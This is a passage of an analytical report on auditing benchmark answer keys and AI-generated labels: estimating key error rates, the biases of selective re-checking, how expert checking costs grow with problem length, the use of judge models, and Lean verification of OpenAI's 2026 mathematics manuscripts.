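Flagging a question on any one objection works well for building a clean set when there are plenty of spare questions, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified, but it's a bad way to estimate an error rate. The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam is partly about whether one objection should be enough. Scale AI, one of the benchmark's two makers, responded to FutureHouse's review with its own check, which put the error rate at 18%, according to an update to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. On a health-focused subset, the rate rose from 18% to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question,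 which brings the two sides' estimates fairly close together.

Simple disagreement with the key is an even weaker measure of its error rate. GPQA, which Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023, is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the right field agreed with the key 65% of the time, or 74% after excluding clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. The other 26% combines further mistakes by these experts with faults in the questions, so someone has to adjudicate the disagreements to find out how often the key is wrong.

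### Re-examining only the mismatches

Adjudicating mismatches can't reveal an error that the model and the expert share, just as comparing two models can't reveal an error that both make. The example with 10,000 labels had at most 15 such cases because the errors were independent. In practice they may not be, since a model and an expert can learn the same mistake from a textbook, and a benchmark's wrong answers can end up in a model's training data.

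Experts therefore also need to check a random sample of the matches. If about 9,300 matches contained 100 shared errors, checking 300 matches would have a 96% chance of finding at least one error. The experts should not know which items are matches, because they may check those less carefully.

Auditing only the tasks that a model often fails will usually miss tests that accept incorrect work, because those tests make tasks easier to pass. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified examined only tasks that o3 often failed, and the two main kinds of flaw it found both made tests reject correct work. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, the automated filter also examined the tests themselves, and the reviewers found dozens that were too lenient.

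Selective checking also favours the model whose answers prompted it. If experts re-examine the key only where one model disagrees with it, every correction leaves that model's score unchanged or raises it. The model also keeps the points it gained by matching a wrong key, because experts never review those answers. When Epoch AI corrected the problem statement in January 2026, it reran only the models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. This was a sensible way to save effort, but a weaker model that could have solved the corrected problem missed about 2 percentage points.

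Zhai and colleagues reduced this risk by having experts screen every question. They also compared the key with repeated answers from several models and let models suggest repairs. On the revised benchmark, the average accuracy of eight leading models rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose original statement or answer was wrong. Most of this increase is probably real, since a model that answers correctly should score higher when the key improves. But Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models often share mistakes, so some of the increase could come from revisions that moved the key towards those mistakes. Experts could test this by reviewing a random sample of the revisions without seeing the models' answers.

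Whenever auditors correct the answer key in a bootstrapping loop, they should also rescore the earlier rounds with the corrected key. Suppose the labels are wrong on 3% of problems in every round. If the auditors score the first round against the faulty key and the fifth against a corrected one, the measured error rate falls from 7.9% to 3%, and the labels seem to have improved when they haven't. If the labels had become worse, the correction could hide the drift completely.

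### The useful life of a key

Even a correct key is useful only for a limited time. When FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, solving 40 of the 41 unpublished problems in the corrected set. The model later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

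Part of the rise came from the correction. If all 19 faulty problems in the original Tier 4 had rejected correct answers, a perfect model would have scored only 62%. The errors were hard to notice while models failed almost everything, because a correct answer rejected by a faulty key is recorded as a failure, just as a wrong answer is. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. A key with many errors can therefore be good enough to rank models but too inaccurate to measure how often a model is wrong.

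Scores on SWE-bench Verified were close to the same kind of limit when OpenAI stopped using it, 18 months after its release. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If models couldn't pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score was 83.6%.

An answer key may have to be retired earlier if it leaks. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the task description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. FrontierMath keeps most of its problems private, although OpenAI, which funded it, has access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see, which is the opposite of what a leak would cause.

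A saturated key can still reveal drift on problems about as hard as those it contains, provided that the answers haven't entered the training data. If a model once solved nearly all the problems and a later version starts to fail them, something has gone wrong.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a newer benchmark that needs no answer key. For each of its 68 problems, a model has to write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The checker can reject a wrong proof even if nobody knows a correct one. People or models still have to translate each problem into Lean, and AI did this for 18 of the 68. Epoch AI warns that the translations may contain errors. If a translation misstates the problem, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

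## How the cost of checking grows with difficulty

Checking the answer to a hard problem can take an expert as long as solving it. The cost of an audit therefore depends on how long the problems are as well as on how many labels the experts check. For an audit that covers several difficulty levels,

total cost = Σ *n*<sub>*d*</sub> · *h*<sub>*d*</sub> · *w*<sub>*d*</sub>

*n*<sub>*d*</sub> is the number of labels checked at level *d*, *h*<sub>*d*</sub> is the expert hours per check, *w*<sub>*d*</sub> is the hourly rate, and Σ means the sum over all levels. The table uses a made-up rate of $100 an hour and the rule that 59 error-free checks exclude an error rate of 5% or more.

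| Hours per check | Hours for 59 checks | Cost | Checks possible in 1,000 hours | Error rate ruled out if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | $5,900 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 16 | 944 | $94,400 | 62 | 4.7% |
| 160 | 9,440 | $944,000 | 6 | 39% |

Auditing all three levels takes 10,443 hours, and the hardest level accounts for 90% of them. One person working full time would need almost five years to audit that level.

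Detecting drift takes more checks than ruling out a high error rate. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% takes about 430 checks per round, which is 6,880 hours for problems that take 16 hours each to check and 68,800 for those that take 160. The hourly rate may also rise with difficulty, since fewer people can do the work, and adding a second reviewer doubles the cost.

### Data on expert hours

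Few studies have measured how long experts need for long problems. METR, which compares AI models with people on software and research tasks, collects such times. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, of which 31 should take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. The previous version had timings for six of 14 long tasks, so METR added long tasks without adding timings. It also changed the time estimates for 26 tasks. Errors in these estimates would affect an audit budget directly, because a problem that takes twice as long as expected costs twice as much to check.

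METR's times could be too high or too low for this purpose. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that they probably overstate an expert's time, because the people METR timed knew less about the background than someone who does the work every day. But METR averages the times using the geometric mean, which can make them too low because it is never above the ordinary average. If one person takes 4 hours and another takes 16, the geometric mean is 8 hours, while the employer pays for an average of 10.

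The mean also leaves out failed attempts. According to a review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, some people gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time after eight hours. If half of attempts fail after eight hours and half succeed after six, each successful timing takes 14 hours of paid work.

METR timed people doing tasks, but an auditor needs to know how long it takes to check an answer. Following a clear derivation may be much quicker than finding it, but checking saves no time if an expert has to solve the problem independently before trusting the answer. Reading the proposed answer first is faster but could lead the expert to repeat its mistake. Timing a few checks at each difficulty level before setting the audit budget would help.

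### If problems keep getting longer

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In METR's January 2026 figures, the horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole trend since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023 and every 88.6 days since 2024. If the problems in a bootstrapping loop started at one hour and lengthened at these rates, the cost of 59 checks would rise as follows.

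| Doubling time | Hours at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 59 | 214 | 775 |
| 130.8 days | 59 | 408 | 2,820 |
| 88.6 days | 59 | 1,025 | 17,800 |

This scenario assumes that developers move to longer problems as fast as models improve, that the trend continues outside software, and that checking time grows in proportion to solving time. If checking time grew only with the square root of solving time, it would increase about fourfold in a year at the fastest rate, instead of 17-fold.

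The trend is uncertain. When METR changed its tasks and software, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending on compute. Half the answers are wrong at the horizon, so a bootstrapping loop would probably use shorter problems. Using shorter problems would lower the initial cost of checking without changing how fast it grows.

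### Dividing the budget between levels

When checks at different levels cost different amounts, the most precise estimate of the overall error rate comes from choosing

*n*<sub>*d*</sub> in proportion to *W*<sub>*d*</sub> · *σ*<sub>*d*</sub> / √*c*<sub>*d*</sub>

*W*<sub>*d*</sub> is the level's share of the batch and *c*<sub>*d*</sub> is the cost of one check. The spread *σ*<sub>*d*</sub> is √(*e*<sub>*d*</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>*d*</sub>)), where *e*<sub>*d*</sub> is the error rate the auditor expects.

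The rule follows from comparing how much an extra dollar of checking reduces the variance at each level. A level adds *W*²*σ*²/*n* to the variance of the overall estimate. One more check lowers this by about *W*²*σ*²/*n*², or *W*²*σ*²/(*n*²*c*) per dollar. If the reduction per dollar is higher at one level than at another, moving money from the lower to the higher improves the estimate. At the best split, the reduction per dollar is the same at every level, which gives the formula.

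The table compares three ways to spend 10,000 hours at a single hourly rate.

| Hours per check | Share of batch | Expected error rate | Equal checks | Proportional to share | Cost-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2% | 56 | 280 | 1,159 |
| 16 | 30% | 5% | 56 | 140 | 225 |
| 160 | 10% | 10% | 56 | 47 | 33 |
| 95% margin, in points | | | ±2.9 | ±1.7 | ±1.4 |

Splitting the checks in proportion to each level's share would take about 14,000 hours to match the precision of the cost-weighted split. But the cost-weighted split leaves only 33 checks at the hardest level. If three of those labels were wrong, the error rate there could be from 3% to 24%. An auditor mainly worried about drift should first set a minimum number of checks for the newest level, then use the formula to allocate the remaining hours.

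### Deciding when to pay an expert

A judge model can grade every label cheaply while experts check a sample and correct its bias. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how large that sample should be. If every label has the same probability *p* of an expert check, the best value is

*p* = √[(*c*<sub>judge</sub>/*c*<sub>expert</sub>) · MSE / (Var − MSE)]

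MSE is the average squared difference between the judge's and the experts' verdicts, and Var is the variance of the experts' verdicts. If the MSE is close to or above Var, the formula no longer applies and experts should check everything.

Suppose 91% of labels are right and the judge is wrong about 4% of them. MSE is then 0.04 and Var is 0.91 × 0.09, or about 0.082. If a judge's verdict costs $1 and an expert's costs $1,600, experts should check 2.4% of the labels that the judge grades. The audit then costs about 51% as much as an expert-only audit of the same precision. Even a free judge could reduce this only to 49%, so the next doubling in the length of the problems would cancel the saving. With a judge that is wrong about 9% of the labels, MSE is above Var, and the rule is to use only experts. (Giving such a judge less weight could still help, within the factor-two limit on what a judge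 can save.)

In the active version of the method, experts check a label more often when the judge is likely to be wrong about it. The probability of a check is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error, up to a maximum of 1. If the judge is wrong on 1% of one kind of problem and 16% of another, experts check the second kind four times as often. The usual weighting by selection probability keeps the overall estimate unbiased.

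To test this, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often people would prefer answers from the older model GPT-4 to those from Claude 2.1, also an older model. The active method reached a typical error of 5 percentage points with about 40% of the usual budget. However, the expensive rater was a majority vote of ten verdicts from another language model, and the researchers had trained the cheap rater to predict that model's verdicts, which may be easier than predicting experts' verdicts. On a question-answering task with human labels, the active method did only slightly better than checking at a fixed rate.

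The method also needs initial checks when there is no data from a similar task. In that case, the researchers used the expensive rater on the first 200 examples to estimate the judge's error. For 160-hour problems, this would take 32,000 hours, more than three times as long as the 59 checks in the first table. The 200 checks count towards the final estimate, but an auditor who has time for them may no longer need the judge.

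Confident mistakes also make the error estimate vary a lot from one audit to the next, though it is still right on average. The experiments used the judge's own confidence to predict its errors, so experts are unlikely to check labels that the judge confidently gets wrong. If such a label has a 1% chance of being selected, an error found there counts as 100 errors.

### Checking the easy levels more heavily

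Easy problems take little effort to check, so an auditor can check enough of them to detect small differences in starting accuracy. Such differences mattered a great deal in Shin and colleagues' grid experiment.

An early error rate, if measured precisely, can also predict later ones. In that experiment, the error rate on two-room grids was 0.45% per room, which implies that 5.7% of 13-room labels would be wrong (1 − 0.9955<sup>13</sup>), close to the measured 6.2%.

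But this can't predict an error that first appears at a harder level, like the one that stopped Shin and colleagues' self-labelling addition models at 10 digits.

Some of the budget should therefore go to the hardest level, even if it covers only a few checks. Six checks will find no errors only 1.6% of the time if half the labels there are wrong, but 53% of the time if 10% are wrong.

### Splitting a long check into parts

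Dividing a long solution into parts makes the checking easier to share but doesn't necessarily reduce the total hours. Suppose a solution takes 160 hours to check and has 20 parts that take eight hours each, and errors occur independently across parts. For fewer than 5% of solutions to be wrong, the error rate per part has to be below 0.26%. Ruling out a higher rate takes 1,169 checks of parts with no errors found, or about 9,350 hours. Checking 59 whole solutions and finding no errors would support the same conclusion about solutions and take 9,440 hours.

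Splitting a solution into parts saves hours when the solution is wrong, because the expert can stop at the first error. If one of a solution's 20 parts is wrong and the expert checks them in random order, finding it takes 10.5 parts on average. A good batch has few wrong solutions, so the saving is small. Splitting also lets 20 specialists finish in a day what would take one expert a month.

A solution can be wrong even when each of its parts is right, as with Shin and colleagues' blocks of digits when a carry crosses from one block to another. Someone therefore also has to check how the parts fit together, which may require an expert who understands the whole solution.

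### When checking is much cheaper than solving

For some problems, the effort needed to check a solution barely depends on how long it took to produce. Running a program can show in seconds whether it gives the right output, even if the program took a month to write. But people still have to write good tests. For its January 2026 update, METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily score well without doing the task properly.

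Checking a forecast or an experiment may only require waiting for the outcome, so the main difficulty is delay. If results take six months and each round of training takes a week, a loop will finish about 26 rounds before the first result arrives. By then, the result applies to a model that developers have long since replaced.

Proof assistants such as Lean check mathematical proofs, so people only have to check the formal statement. If reading a statement takes two hours, 59 labels take 118 hours, whether an expert would have needed 16 hours or 160 to check each proof.

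Reusing statements spreads this review effort further. For Lean's AI formalization leaderboard, people carefully review new problems, and submitted solutions are then checked automatically. A held-out set of formal problems could work the same way. Experts would review it once, and tests in every later round would take almost no extra effort. By contrast, a loop like R-Zero would need experts to review new statements in every round.

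### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. They show what happens when a model produces hard answers faster than people can check them, though they don't come from an audit of bootstrapped labels. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems. Each result took an average amount of computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Experts typically need months or years to review a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

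OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors within 24 hours of their release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* traces the withdrawals to a sign error in a proof and adds that OpenAI revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but that figure isn't an estimate of the error rate, because some revisions only clarified conditions and readers chose what to examine instead of drawing a random sample.

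About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the other proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

If the Lean proofs establish everything that the formalized results claim, between 0% and 58% of the main results could be wrong. Checking a random sample of 59 results without Lean proofs and finding no errors would lower the upper limit to about 3% (5% of 58%). At 160 hours per check, this would take 9,440 hours. Auditing only the results with Lean proofs would take much less time but would not detect errors in the others.

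Finding an answer can be cheap. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in 249 pages, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000. At $100 an hour, the same sum would pay an expert for 20 hours of checking, or about five minutes per page. The estimate excludes the work of writing the manuscripts and formalizing the proofs.

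### Comparing the Lean proof with the written one

A Lean proof can be correct while the written proof it was translated from is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked the model to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

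If developers trained the model on the written proof, the model would learn from its false argument, even though Lean had confirmed that the claim is true. This problem does not arise if the label is only "true" or "false", or if developers train on the Lean proof itself.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One step in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it proves a weaker claim. For another bound, the Lean code uses a different formula and a different argument.

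Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so people may still be able to check a particular translation.

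Checking only the final theorem is easier, but the proof must be of exactly the statement people approved. In the blog post *Updates*, the researcher gasstationmanager (2026) recommends keeping theorem statements in separate files and using software to verify that each proof matches its file. Experts can then review the short statements, but they also need to check any new definitions the statements use.

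Long results may still take experts a long time to interpret. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, and left five physicists to decide when to release it, which they did about a month later. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on the mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog, when the physicists assessed the main result, they mostly checked whether the Lean code matched the claims in words.

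The post also disputes OpenAI's description of part of the work as a unified completion of the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics. It objects that the construction has no Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. A proof checker can't settle this dispute, because it concerns the description of the result and not the logic of the proof.

### Tasks without a cheap check

The table lists what a cheap check can cover and what it leaves for people.

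| Task | Cheap check | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | Run tests | Make sure the tests cover the task |
| Formal proofs | Run a proof checker | Compare the statement with the intended problem |
| Short-term forecasts and experiments | Wait for the outcome | Make sure the outcome answers the question |
| Proofs in ordinary language | None until someone formalizes them | Check every step |
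| Legal arguments, policy advice, judgements of importance | None | Assess the whole answer |

Proofs in ordinary language were already straining the supply of graders in 2025. In June of that year, the mathematician Terence Tao said of olympiad-level proofs, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Research proofs are even harder to grade. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to tell without expert review whether its answers to ten research problems are correct. Better translation into Lean could allow software to check more of these proofs.

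The last row is less likely to change. Lean can't determine whether a theorem is important, and no program can settle whether a legal argument is fair. Advice about a ten-year policy has an outcome, but it comes too late to use in the loop, and nobody will see what would have happened under a different policy.
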